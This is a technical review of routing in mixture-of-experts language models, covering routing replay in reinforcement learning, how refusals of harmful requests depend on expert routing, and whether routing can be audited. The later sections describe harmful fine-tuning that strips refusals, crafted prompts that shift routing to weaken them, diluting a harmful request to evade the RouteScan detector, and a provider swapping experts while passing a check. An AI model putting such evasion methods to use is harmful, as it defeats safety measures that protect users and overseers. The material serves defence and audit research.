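For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the records take up 768 bytes per token, 1/128 of the space needed for the stored attention values. Ma and colleagues found that R3 made training about 3.5% slower.

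Routing is harder to control when the weights are updated partway through an answer. Some systems pause unfinished answers, update the weights and let the new model continue. The new model reprocesses the first part of the answer and may select different experts for it. Training on the first part then requires the old expert selection, but the second part was generated using the new selection for the first part. One training pass can't reproduce both selections. A system can train on the two parts separately, which takes more computation, or make the new model use the old experts when it reprocesses the first part.

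### What R3 prevented

R3 was the method used in the earlier test, which made Megatron use SGLang's experts and so halved the divergence between the two engines for Qwen3-30B-A3B. R3 also roughly halved the divergence for Mixtral and Moonlight, and cut it by 71% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A mixture-of-experts model doesn't always have a larger mismatch than a dense one. Even without replay, Moonlight's divergence was 0.00037, below the 0.00064 of the dense Qwen3-8B.

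Ma and colleagues then trained models with and without R3, using GRPO in both cases. The table gives the best average score during each run. The tasks are mathematics problems except in the last row, where the model fixes software over several turns.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | Without R3 | With R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tuned to follow instructions | 8 | 48.8, collapsed at step 120 | 68.1 |
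| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tuned to follow instructions | 1 | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 1 | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tuned on long reasoning | 1 | 75.3, collapsed at step 40 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tuned on long reasoning | 1 | 23.6, collapsed at step 100 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software tasks | 1 | 31.8, collapsed at step 90 | 38.6 |

No run with R3 collapsed within 180 steps, or within 250 steps for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Adding R3 to GSPO also raised the score in the first setting from 66.8 to 69.0.

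In the runs with one update per batch, the weights don't change between writing an answer and learning from it, so staleness can't explain those collapses. This points to the mismatch between the engines. In the second row's run without R3, the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens after step 60. With R3, the share stayed below 0.01%.

The routing mismatch was probably a cause of the collapse, rather than a symptom of a model that was already failing, because R3 changes only which experts run in training, and the collapse disappeared when it was used.

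Another remedy, truncated importance sampling (TIS), corrects the probabilities without changing the routing. It weights each token by the ratio between the engines' probabilities, capped at 2 in these tests. With one update per batch, TIS prevented collapse on the base model but not on the instruction-tuned one, and R3 scored higher on both. Combining the two scored slightly lower than R3 alone.

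### When replay helps

In their later paper, Zheng and colleagues found that the best choice depends on how often the trainer reuses each batch. They argue that replay improves a model that has to use the recorded experts, when the aim is to improve one that chooses its own.

R2 doesn't change the model this way in the first update on a batch, because the training engine would select the recorded experts anyway. R3 can change the model even in that first update, because the inference engine may have selected different experts. In return, both methods keep the ratios closer to 1.

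They tested this by training a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems.

| Updates per batch | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Correcting the ratio between engines was enough, and R3 brought no gain |
| 2 | R2 did better than R3 |
| 4 or 8 | R3 did better, and R2 failed to keep training stable when reuse was heavy |

With more than one update per batch, training needed limits on the ratio as well as replay. In the runs with two and four updates, removing either one made training collapse early.

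The result for one update per batch conflicts with the large gains that Ma and colleagues found. Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons: the earlier runs lasted only 180 steps, and those runs used 16-bit numbers to generate answers, while the later ones used 8-bit. Lower precision creates mismatches unrelated to routing, which replay can't remove. In the 8-bit runs, training without the ratio correction collapsed quickly even with R3. The correction may therefore be essential at 8 bits, even though R3 alone can be enough at 16.

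This later paper tested a token-by-token algorithm and left limits applied to whole answers for future work, so it doesn't directly contradict the claim that GSPO makes replay unnecessary.

### Discarding answers instead of replaying experts

Jin and colleagues argue that replay biases the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. If the current router would choose expert C but replay forces the token through expert B, C gets no direct training signal from that token. C may be the expert that most needs to learn, because it is the one the updated model would use.

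They prove that replay can produce a different gradient from the one that the current router's own choices would give, but they don't show how large this bias is. The proof takes the gradient under current routing as the standard, so it doesn't settle which experts should learn. Ma and colleagues start from the opposite view, that only the experts that helped to write an answer should learn from it, and that training others adds noise.

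Router Drift Control, their alternative, lets the current router choose freely and discards the answers whose routing has changed most:

1. For each answer and layer, it calculates what share of the selections went to each expert, once for the inference engine and once for the training engine.
2. It measures the total variation distance between the two sets of shares and averages it over all layers.
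3. It ranks answers of similar length by this score and leaves the highest 8% out of the update.

The score is based on expert usage, so opposite swaps cancel out, as in the earlier toy case. It detects a general shift towards certain experts but can miss many separate flips.

In the tests, training started from the finished Qwen3-30B-A3B model, which generated answers at 8-bit precision. Router Drift Control was always combined with TIS. The table shows the average of each method's best scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an annual mathematics competition.

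| Updates per batch | GRPO | R3 | TIS | TIS and Router Drift Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| 4 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Writing and training at the same time | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

Adding Router Drift Control to TIS made no difference with one update per batch, but it added 5.3 points with 16 updates per batch. It also helped when the inference engine kept generating answers while the training engine updated the weights, so that some answers came from older weights.

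The comparison with R3 is less fair, because R3 ran without TIS. Zheng and colleagues had found that R3 fails at 8 bits without a correction for the mismatch between engines. TIS alone beat R3 in three of the four settings, so much of the advantage over R3 may come from TIS. A run with both R3 and TIS would show how much discarding answers adds.

Jin and colleagues also don't report a run that discards 8% of answers at random. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the routing score picks out the harmful answers or whether just training on slightly fewer answers helps when a batch gets many updates.

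### Predicting the next selection

Predictive Routing Replay, or PR², keeps replay but tries to avoid forcing outdated experts. Dong and colleagues add a small predictor to each router. It reads the same hidden vector h as the router and adds a correction to the scores:

predicted scores = Wh + Ph

The predictor's weights P start at zero, so at first the method behaves like ordinary R2. After the first update on a batch, training adjusts P so that the predicted probabilities match those of the updated router. For the next batch, the system records the experts with the highest predicted scores and replays them. The predictor therefore learns how the router tends to change during a batch and applies that change in advance. It adds less than 1% to the experts' computation for each token.

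A second version, PR³, does the same for R3, so the predicted experts also run while the model generates its answers. The table gives the average scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on four mathematics competitions after training.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | R2 | PR² | R3 | PR³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
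| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 | 37.8 | 40.0 |

Prediction raised R2's scores by 8 to 13 points but R3's by only 2 to 3. R3 also beat R2 with two updates per batch, although Zheng and colleagues had found R2 better in that setting. PR² improved on R2 by less on other models, with gains of 1.2 to 3.4 points for Moonlight and less than one point for OLMoE.

Better prediction of the experts may not explain the whole gain on Qwen3. At the end of training with two updates per batch, the recorded set of experts exactly matched the current router's choice in 88.8% of decisions with R2 and 91.5% with PR². This 2.7-percentage-point improvement seems small beside the 9-point gain in accuracy, although a few flips on important tokens could matter a lot.

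### Why the methods are hard to rank

No published comparison includes both PR² and Router Drift Control. The studies all use versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but their training conditions differ.

| Study of | Starting model | Answers per batch | Updates per batch | Longest answer in training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | Base and fine-tuned | 2,048 | 1, 4 or 8 | 30,720 |
| R2 against R3 | Fine-tuned | 1,024 to 8,192 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 32,768 |
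| Router Drift Control | Finished model | 2,048 | 1, 4 or 16 | 20,480 |
| PR² | Base | 512 | 2, 4 or 8 | About 16,000 |

The learning rates also differ. Ma and colleagues and Dong and colleagues lowered the rate when they made more updates per batch, so that the total change in the weights stayed similar. Jin and colleagues used the same rate for 1, 4 and 16 updates. Their run with 16 updates therefore probably moved the weights much further before the model wrote new answers. That would favour any method that removes the most outdated answers.

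The evidence for controlling routing or its effects is stronger than the evidence for any one method. In the three studies with a plain GRPO baseline, every correction did better than GRPO when the trainer made more than one update to Qwen3 from each batch of mathematics problems. With only one update per batch, correcting the probabilities may be enough.

### Freezing the router

Freezing the router's weights, a simpler way to try to limit changes in expert selection, did not prevent collapse when Ma and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with one update per batch. The model collapsed at about step 120 instead of step 105. Its best score was 62.5, compared with 61.7 for a trainable router and 70.7 for R3.

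Freezing had a very different result in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Xiaomi team that also worked on R3. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about a trillion parameters and selects 8 of 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. When the router was trainable, reinforcement learning quickly made the model overuse a few experts. The report gives figures for one layer, the ninth.

| | Start of training | Trainable router, step 20 | Frozen router |
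|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in load (standard deviation / mean) | 0.78 | 2.0 | About 0.7 |
| Load on the busiest expert, relative to the mean | 6 times | 16 times | About 5.5 times |
| Experts with less than a tenth of the mean load | 0.5% | 22% | Near 1% |

The average expert receives 8/384, or about 2%, of tokens. The busiest expert's share therefore rose from about one token in eight to one in three, while more than 80 experts received almost none.

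To find the cause, the team restored only the router's original weights in the model from step 20. The load returned almost to its starting balance, and benchmark scores didn't change. Changes to the router's weights, rather than the other weights, had therefore caused the imbalance. The team then froze the router for the main training run, and scores continued to improve normally.

The two tests concern different failures, which the earlier formula for a change in the scores helps to separate:

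z′ − z = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h

The collapse that R3 prevents can begin even when two engines run the same weights. W′ then equals W, so freezing the router makes no difference. Rounding still gives the engines slightly different hidden vectors, and W(h′ − h) can reverse a near-tie between experts. With several updates per batch, training the rest of the model also changes h, so the selected experts can change even if the router is frozen, as they did with the nearly frozen router in Moonlight's supervised fine-tuning.

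The load imbalance came from the other term, (W′ − W)h, as changes in the router's weights sent more and more tokens to the same experts. This can happen even when both engines select the same experts, and R3 would only repeat those selections, so replay doesn't prevent it. Freezing the router does not prevent the mismatch between engines.

The failures also do different kinds of damage. In the collapsed runs, the model lost its ability to solve problems. In MiMo-V2.6-Pro, restoring the router did not change the scores, so at step 20 the imbalance mainly affected speed and memory. The restored router must also have sent many tokens to different experts, so unchanged benchmark scores are poor evidence of unchanged routing.

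Xiaomi used both remedies, freezing the router and replaying the inference engine's choices with R3, but some training jobs still ran out of memory. The load was fairly even over a full batch, but within one small part of a batch, a group of processors received more than 30 times the average number of tokens at one layer.

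## Does the refusal of harmful requests depend on routing staying the same?

Refusals depend partly on routing. When researchers force a model to use different experts, it can start or stop refusing. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals also changes the routing of harmful requests. But fine-tuning changes the hidden vectors too, and those changes can weaken refusals even if every token keeps its experts.

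### The claim that a few experts carry refusals

Safety-critical experts are those whose removal sharply reduces a model's refusals of harmful requests. Researchers look for them by comparing how often the router selects each expert for different kinds of request. They then switch off the experts whose selection rates differ most and count the refusals again.

*SAFEx* (2025) reports that switching off 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate by 22%. Each token uses 384 expert picks, and those 12 experts could account for at most 3% of them. *SAFEx* also distinguishes experts that help recognize harmful content from experts that control the response. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2026) reports that switching selected experts on or off across six models raised safety by up to 20% or lowered it by 41%.

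These tests show that some experts matter for refusals. A difference in how often the router selects an expert is weaker evidence, because harmful requests are often about weapons or fraud and the expert may simply process those subjects. *RARE* (2026) compared routing when a model was given a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. The routing differed much less between these two answers than between refusals of different requests. Translation, programming and harmful requests also formed separate groups, and routing stayed similar within the translation and programming groups even when requests were altered to provoke a refusal. Routing in *RARE*'s tests therefore varied more with the subject than with the decision to refuse.

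### Harmful and harmless prompts mostly share experts

Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, found little difference in Mixtral-8x7B's routing between harmful and harmless prompts. The model has 32 layers of 8 experts, or 256 layer-expert pairs. On average, the 154 most-used pairs covered 80% of the routing for a harmful prompt, compared with 151 for a harmless one. Perfectly even use would require 205. When Siddiky averaged the routing over each group of prompts before counting pairs, the difference reversed, with 174 for harmful prompts and 176 for harmless ones.

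Siddiky also compared the pairs one by one, since two kinds of prompt could each use 150 pairs without using the same 150. Of the 256 pairs, Siddiky classed 216 as shared. The router used 18 clearly more for harmful prompts and 22 clearly more for harmless ones. Siddiky concludes that no small fixed set of experts explains harmful behaviour.

The study was a course project with only ten prompts in each group, and Siddiky chose the cutoff for "shared" by inspecting the data. Specialized experts are also hard to find in Mixtral, because it has few experts per layer and uses them almost evenly. Experts may be more specialized in a model with 128 per layer.

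Suppressing five experts still weakened Mixtral's refusals, from 24 to 14 per 100 harmful prompts in one test and from 34 to 22 in another that chose the five differently. Both sets consisted of experts that had scored higher for harmless prompts, so an expert can contribute to refusals without specializing in harmful requests. The effect is uncertain, though, because the two tests differed by 10 refusals before any suppression, and Siddiky didn't try suppressing five random experts. In the first test, 18 prompts lost their refusal and 8 gained one, and an imbalance at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The second test is stronger evidence, with 15 refusals lost and 3 gained.

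Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suggest that some experts look more specialized than they are when researchers count only each token's top expert. In GPT-OSS-20B, a few experts stood out on harmful prompts under this count, but most of the concentration disappeared when all four selected experts were counted. Counting all four is better for this model because the top expert's weight is only 1.1 times the fourth's.

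Marbut and colleagues also looked for where the refusal signal lies in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. Interventions based on expert outputs had, on average, 54–78% of the effect of an intervention based on a whole layer's output, so part of the signal seems to bypass the experts. This part appeared to grow when the model's instructions included safety rules. They suggest that attention carries the instructions' influence, but didn't test attention separately.

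Losing a small set of experts can therefore weaken a model's refusals. But those experts may not contain the whole refusal mechanism, so the model could stop refusing even if it keeps them.

### Drift and unsafe answers rise together

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied how fine-tuning changes the routing of harmful requests. Their measure, safety routing drift, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the router's probabilities before and after fine-tuning, taken at the last token of each harmful request, just before the model starts its answer. They also had the model answer the requests and used a separate safety model, Llama Guard 4, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

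They fine-tuned three models on each of two datasets. One contained about 5,500 harmless general instructions and answers. The other combined 5,000 dialogue summaries with 500 harmful examples, as a customer of a fine-tuning service might do to remove a model's refusals. Drift and the share of unsafe answers rose together in all six runs, and the share rose more with the harmful examples. The table gives the correlation between drift and the share of unsafe answers over each run.

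| Model | Harmless data | Data with harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These correlations are less informative than they look. The reported significance levels correspond to about 11 checkpoints per run, and neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

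The drift was also small in absolute terms, at no more than about 0.003. By Pinsker's inequality, at most 4% of the router's probability moved from some experts to others on average. A shift of that size can swap many near-tied experts or none, so the measure can't show how often harmful requests stopped reaching the experts that support refusals.

### Penalizing the drift

Kim and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift with a method called SafeMoE. It adds a penalty that compares the original router scores z with the current scores z′ on 100 harmful requests:

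penalty = average over requests and layers of KL( softmax(z/τ) ‖ softmax(z′/τ) )

KL is the same divergence as before, again measured at the last token. A smaller temperature τ magnifies the differences between scores, which concentrates the penalty on the highest-scoring experts. For each task, Kim and colleagues chose the smallest τ that reduced accuracy by no more than 1%.

The method first records how the original model routes all 100 requests. Fine-tuning then runs as usual, except that after each of the three passes through the training data, the method goes through the harmful requests and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. This added 17 seconds to an 809-second run, or about 2%.

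The table shows what percentage of each model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Kim and colleagues trained the first three models on summaries mixed with harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
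| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The penalty hardly affected what the models learned from the summaries. OLMoE's summary score was 48.9 with the penalty and 49.3 without it. Protection was weaker when OLMoE was trained to write database queries instead: 17% of its answers were unsafe with the penalty, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning. On a second set of harmful requests, the OLMoE model trained on summaries gave unsafe answers to 6% with the penalty and 80% without it.

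The drift was largest in OLMoE's upper layers, and applying the penalty only to the upper half of the model protected it about as well as applying the penalty to every layer. The reason may be that changes in the hidden vector build up from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues suggest another reason, that models distinguish harmful from harmless content mainly after the middle layers.

### Is the changed routing the cause?

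For the runs in the table, Kim and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention weights. LoRA trains small additions to chosen weight matrices and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The routers and experts kept their original weights, so all the drift came from changes in the hidden vectors, the term W(Δh) in the earlier formula.

The changed vectors could have weakened refusals by sending tokens to different experts. But they could have weakened refusals even with the same experts selected, if the vectors reaching those experts no longer marked the request as harmful. The changed vectors would then have caused both the routing drift and the unsafe answers, so the two would correlate even though the drift didn't cause the unsafe answers.

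The penalty is an intervention, so it provides better evidence than the correlation, but it affects more than routing. Because the routers are frozen, the penalty can restore their scores only by restoring part of the hidden vector. OLMoE's router computes 64 scores from a vector of 2,048 coordinates, and adding the same amount to all 64 doesn't change the softmax output. The penalty therefore limits changes to the vector along up to 63 directions in every layer. If later layers use some of those directions to detect harmful requests, the penalty could preserve refusals even if no token had changed experts.

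The penalty also gives the model extra training on harmful requests. SafeInstr, one of the defences Kim and colleagues used for comparison, partly controls for this because it adds examples of safe behaviour to the training data without constraining the routers. In the summary runs, SafeInstr left OLMoE with 46% unsafe answers, compared with 5% for the penalty, but left Qwen1.5-MoE with only 11%. Extra safety training can therefore explain little of the penalty's benefit in OLMoE but possibly much of it in Qwen1.5-MoE. The penalty also made the routers favour the top-ranked experts more than they did in the original models, so it did more than preserve the original routing.

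Kim and colleagues see further support in a run that trained all of OLMoE's weights, including the experts. The penalty reduced unsafe answers from 58% to 2%, even though training on the harmful examples could change the experts directly. But the penalty could change every weight too, so the same objection applies.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by recording which experts each model selects and their mixture weights, then running each model with the other's recorded routing, as in routing replay. The explanations predict different results for these runs.

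| Model weights | Routing taken from | If only routing matters | If only the vectors matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fine-tuned model | Refusals are lost | Refusals remain |
| Fine-tuned | Original model | Refusals return | Refusals stay lost |

Intermediate results would mean that both contribute. The experiment also needs a control that randomly changes the same number of expert selections, because forcing unfamiliar routing on a model can disrupt it in ways unrelated to safety. A model that produces nonsense gives few harmful answers, so the experimenter should check that the model still answers harmless questions well.

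Kim and colleagues ran the second row of this experiment for *SafeMoE*, their 2026 conference presentation. Restoring the fine-tuned model's initial routing reduced its harmful answers, which is direct evidence that routing contributes to refusal. The presentation doesn't report the size of the reduction or a random control.

Studies from 2026, including Liang, Wang and colleagues' *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that crafted prompts can shift routing and weaken refusals. Liang and colleagues also trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse three kinds of these prompts, which raised the share of harmless answers to 99–100%. The share fell to 54–61% when they forced the trained model to process the prompts with its original routing.

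The original model had given harmless answers to 10–47% of the prompts, depending on the type of prompt. Restoring the original routing therefore removed between half and three-quarters of the improvement. The rest remained, so the training had also changed how the model processed tokens sent along their old routes. This is the best evidence that routing is a substantial cause of refusals but not the only one. However, it comes from one small model, and there was again no control with random routing changes.

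### Making refusals less dependent on the route

If a model's refusals depend on a few experts, it can lose those refusals through routing drift that hardly affects its average performance. Spreading safety behaviour across more experts should help, but how much depends on the size of the drift. Suppose 12 experts support refusals, and the probability that each is still selected for a given request after fine-tuning equals the top-k overlap.

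| Top-k overlap | All 12 experts remain | At least 9 of 12 remain |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 54% | 99.8% |
| 47%, as in Moonlight | 0.01% | 5% |

These figures are only illustrative, because real flips cluster. They suggest that a model that can refuse with any nine of the twelve experts would keep refusing harmful requests under mild drift, but not under drift like Moonlight's. To keep refusing under drift like Moonlight's, the model would also need the replacement experts to support refusals.

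Liang and colleagues came closer to this with RASA, a method that finds the experts a model uses unusually often when a crafted prompt succeeds. RASA trains only those experts to refuse, with the router frozen, and in alternate steps trains the router to treat crafted prompts like plain harmful requests. Liang and colleagues call the experts in need of repair "safety-critical", which is almost the reverse of the usual meaning. After this training, forcing OLMoE to use its original routing reduced the share of harmless answers only from 100% to 94–96%. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because RASA had changed the routing much less than full training had, so restoring the original routing was also a smaller disturbance.

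RASA trains about 10–15% of the experts in each layer, and the repaired behaviour still depended heavily on them. Returning those experts to their original weights cut harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while returning the same number of randomly chosen experts cut them only to 92%. Refusals that survive a change of route can therefore still fail if the experts' weights change, as they can during ordinary fine-tuning.

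The repair also made models refuse more harmless questions. On sensitive but harmless subjects, Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate rose from 5% to 9–24% after RASA, depending on the training prompts. Training all the weights raised it to 50–97%. If every expert learned to refuse readily, harmless requests would have fewer routes to a useful answer, so experts also need to learn when not to refuse.

*SEAL* (2026) instead strengthens safety in the shared experts, which run for every token. In four models, it found that safety-relevant neurons were 63–89% as dense in shared experts as in the experts the router chooses from. Routing flips can't remove a shared expert, but changed hidden vectors can still affect its output, and fine-tuning can change its weights. The approach also requires a model with shared experts, such as DeepSeek-V2-Lite or Llama 4 Scout. OLMoE, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have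 none.

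## Is routing stable enough to audit?

Routing is stable enough to show which experts a kind of text tends to use, and a record made during a run can show which experts processed a particular token. Routing is weaker evidence that a request was harmful, and a routing pattern alone can't show that an expert caused an answer. An auditor, such as a regulator or a provider's safety team, might make any of these claims from the same data, but each claim depends on a different kind of stability.

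| Claim | What has to stay the same | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| These experts processed this token | Nothing, if the system recorded them during the run, but every selection if someone has to reproduce the record later | A trustworthy record, or an exact rerun |
| This kind of text tends to use these experts | Average usage on new samples of that text | Tests on text that the auditor did not use to find the pattern |
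| This routing pattern signals harmful use | The difference between harmful and harmless requests, even when users try to hide it | Error rates on realistic traffic |
| This expert causes this behaviour | The effect of changing the expert | Interventions, compared with the same intervention on random experts |

### Why an average can hold when single records change

Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens of medical text and one layer sends 300 of them to expert 7. In a second run with slightly different rounding, 40 of those tokens go to other experts and 38 new ones go to expert 7. Expert 7's share of the tokens falls only from 30.0% to 29.8%, but 78 tokens are routed differently. If one of the 40 was the name of a drug, the claim that expert 7 processed that name is true only of the first run.

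The average changes little because tokens that leave and tokens that arrive mostly cancel out. If each of the 78 changes were equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be about √78, or 9 tokens, which is 0.9 percentage points. 100 times as much text would produce 100 times as many changes, but the typical net change would grow only tenfold in tokens, so it would shrink to 0.09 percentage points. Averaging doesn't remove a shift in one direction, such as the one that load balancing causes during fine-tuning.

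*DuoMI* (2026), which studies models that send text through the same layers more than once, therefore measures the change in average expert usage separately from the change in each token's experts. As in the earlier toy case, average usage can stay the same even when every token is sent to entirely different experts.

An average can also be stable because it contains little information. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) reports that texts of fewer than 64 tokens used 75% of the layer-expert pairs in a model, while texts of more than 1,000 tokens used 96%. The usage profile of a long text therefore mixes many kinds of token, and it gives most of the weight to the easy ones. In 658 generated texts, the quarter of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability typically accounted for 72% of the total prediction loss, but they make up only a quarter of a usage profile.

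### Recording the experts for a single token

A 1,000-token answer from Qwen3-30B-A3B involves 48,000 routing decisions. Even if only one decision in a million flipped, about 5% of such answers would contain a change. Ma and colleagues found that about one decision in ten differed between two programs with the same weights, so rerunning an answer in another program won't recover the record of which experts the model used. The system has to store that record as it generates the answer. Training systems with routing replay already do this. For this model, the record takes 768 bytes per token, or 768 GB a day for a service that processes a billion tokens daily.

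An outsider may still want to check that the record is genuine. Exact integer arithmetic makes this simple, because with it Karim got identical routes on every type of hardware and software tested, as long as the numeric settings and order of execution stayed fixed.

For ordinary floating-point models, the margin lemma suggests a looser check. The auditor reruns the text, forces the model to use the recorded experts in the earlier layers, and looks at the scores in the next layer. Suppose rounding can move the gap between two scores by up to 0.02. If a recorded expert scores 2.27 and the best expert left out scores 2.28, rounding could explain the choice, but it couldn't if the recorded expert scored only 1.90. Without forcing the earlier experts, a single change of expert caused by rounding could lead to large differences in later layers.

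With a tolerance of 0.05, close to the lowest median margin that Felicio measured, a dishonest provider could swap the last selected expert for the next one in up to about half of all decisions and still pass this check. Nobody seems to have tested such a check on a commercial service.

Detailed routing records also create a privacy problem. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* describes a decoder, trained on the records of 100 million tokens, that recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from gpt-oss-20b's expert selections alone. A simpler decoder that processed one token at a time recovered 63.1%. This is possible because the selections across 24 layers can carry up to an estimated 206 bits of information per token, while identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes only about 18 bits. Replacing some of the recorded experts with random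 ones made the text harder to recover but didn't fully protect it.

### Linking experts to kinds of text

Expert-usage profiles can identify some kinds of text well. In *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, a simple classifier used OLMoE's profiles to sort 80 prompts into programming, mathematics, stories and factual questions with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The average similarity between profiles was 0.84 for prompts of the same kind and 0.62 for prompts of different kinds. Random but balanced routing gave a value between the two, so load balancing alone doesn't explain the pattern.

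The four kinds of prompt also differ in vocabulary and punctuation, so the classifier may have detected those differences instead of the task. The result shows that expert usage can be informative, but with only one model and 20 prompts of each kind, it doesn't establish how widely this holds.

Labelling a single expert is riskier than recognizing a whole profile. *RouterInterp* (2026) contrasts the hypothesis that an expert specializes in one coherent subject with the hypothesis that it specializes in a collection of small, unrelated ones. An expert of the second kind might process both drug doses and football scores, so its usage would rise on medical text, but a rise would not show that the text was medical. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* suggests that groups of experts across several layers may be easier to interpret than single experts.

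A profile built on one model may also fail on another. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), different models that solved the same question shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as one model shared between different questions. The paper argues that experts appear specialized because texts on different subjects produce different hidden vectors, and tokens with similar vectors tend to go to similar experts. In deep layers, the same word can go to different experts in different contexts, which an auditor would miss by labelling each expert from the words it receives most often.

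### Detecting harmful requests from the load on experts

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, tried to detect harmful requests without reading them. RouteScan counts how many processor threads each expert uses while the model processes a prompt. On OLMoE, this count rose linearly with the number of tokens sent to the expert, so it shows how much the prompt uses each expert. RouteScan adds four statistics per layer, such as the share of experts in use, for a total of 1,088 numbers per prompt on OLMoE. It keeps the numbers that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in training and combines them in a weighted sum.

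The researchers trained RouteScan on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on one it had not seen. They made the harmless examples by copying the harmful prompts and replacing the dangerous words. The table gives the range of results over four test collections and two types of GPU. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

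| Model | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.976–0.999 | 89–96% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.950–0.989 | 88–95% |
| OLMoE | 0.919–0.999 | 85–98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.927–0.998 | 85–96% |

RouteScan also detected harmful requests disguised with techniques it had not seen in training. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, AUROC was at least 0.954. But accuracy was only 85% in the worst case, because the cutoff RouteScan had learned in training for separating harmful from harmless scores didn't suit the new prompts.

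These results can be consistent with Siddiky's finding that Mixtral used mostly the same experts for harmful and harmless prompts. A detector can work without experts that only harmful requests use, by adding up many small differences in usage, none of which would identify a harmful request alone. RouteScan's tests did not include Mixtral, so the two studies can't be compared directly.

RouteScan may detect dangerous words rather than the user's intent, because each harmless prompt in the test differed from its harmful partner mainly in those words. If so, it could classify a safety engineer's question about explosives as harmful. RouteScan also measures routing only while the model processes the prompt, so it can't show whether the model refused.

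An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the detector correctly classifies about 90% of both harmful and harmless requests, then out of 100,000 requests it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The real share could be higher, because most ordinary requests look less like harmful ones than the edited copies did. The detector could still be useful as a first filter before a closer check, but a flag alone would be poor evidence against a user.

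Lv and colleagues did not report tests after fine-tuning, in batches that mix several users' requests, or against users who knowingly try to evade the detector. Each of these could matter. For example, if an expert receives 12% of the tokens in harmful requests and 8% in harmless ones, adding 900 tokens of harmless text to a 100-token harmful request lowers the expert's share to about 8.4%, which is hard to distinguish from 8%. Mixed batches would have a similar effect, because an expert's thread count covers all the tokens it processes at once. A provider could avoid the batching problem by counting each request's tokens in software, but users could still dilute their own requests.

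The load figures revealed less than token-by-token records. An attacker trying to reconstruct medical prompts from them recovered no names, dates or other exact details. But the figures still helped distinguish cancer-related prompts from others, with an AUROC of about 0.75, so they aren't anonymous.

### A router that keeps a record of its reasons

A list of selected experts doesn't explain why the router selected them. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) changed the model so that an auditor can trace part of the reason. Each token carries an extra list of 128 numbers, called the state, which the routers read but the experts do not. The router's scores become

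z = Wh + Vs

where s is the state and V is a second weight matrix. The state starts at zero, and after each mixture-of-experts layer the model adds a learned update to it. The state is therefore the sum of all earlier updates, and the model keeps these in a ledger. For two experts a and b, the state's effect on the gap between their scores splits exactly into one part per earlier layer:

(v_a − v_b) · s = Σ (v_a − v_b) · Δs_l, summed over the earlier layers l

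where v_a and v_b are the experts' rows in V and Δs_l is the update made after layer l.

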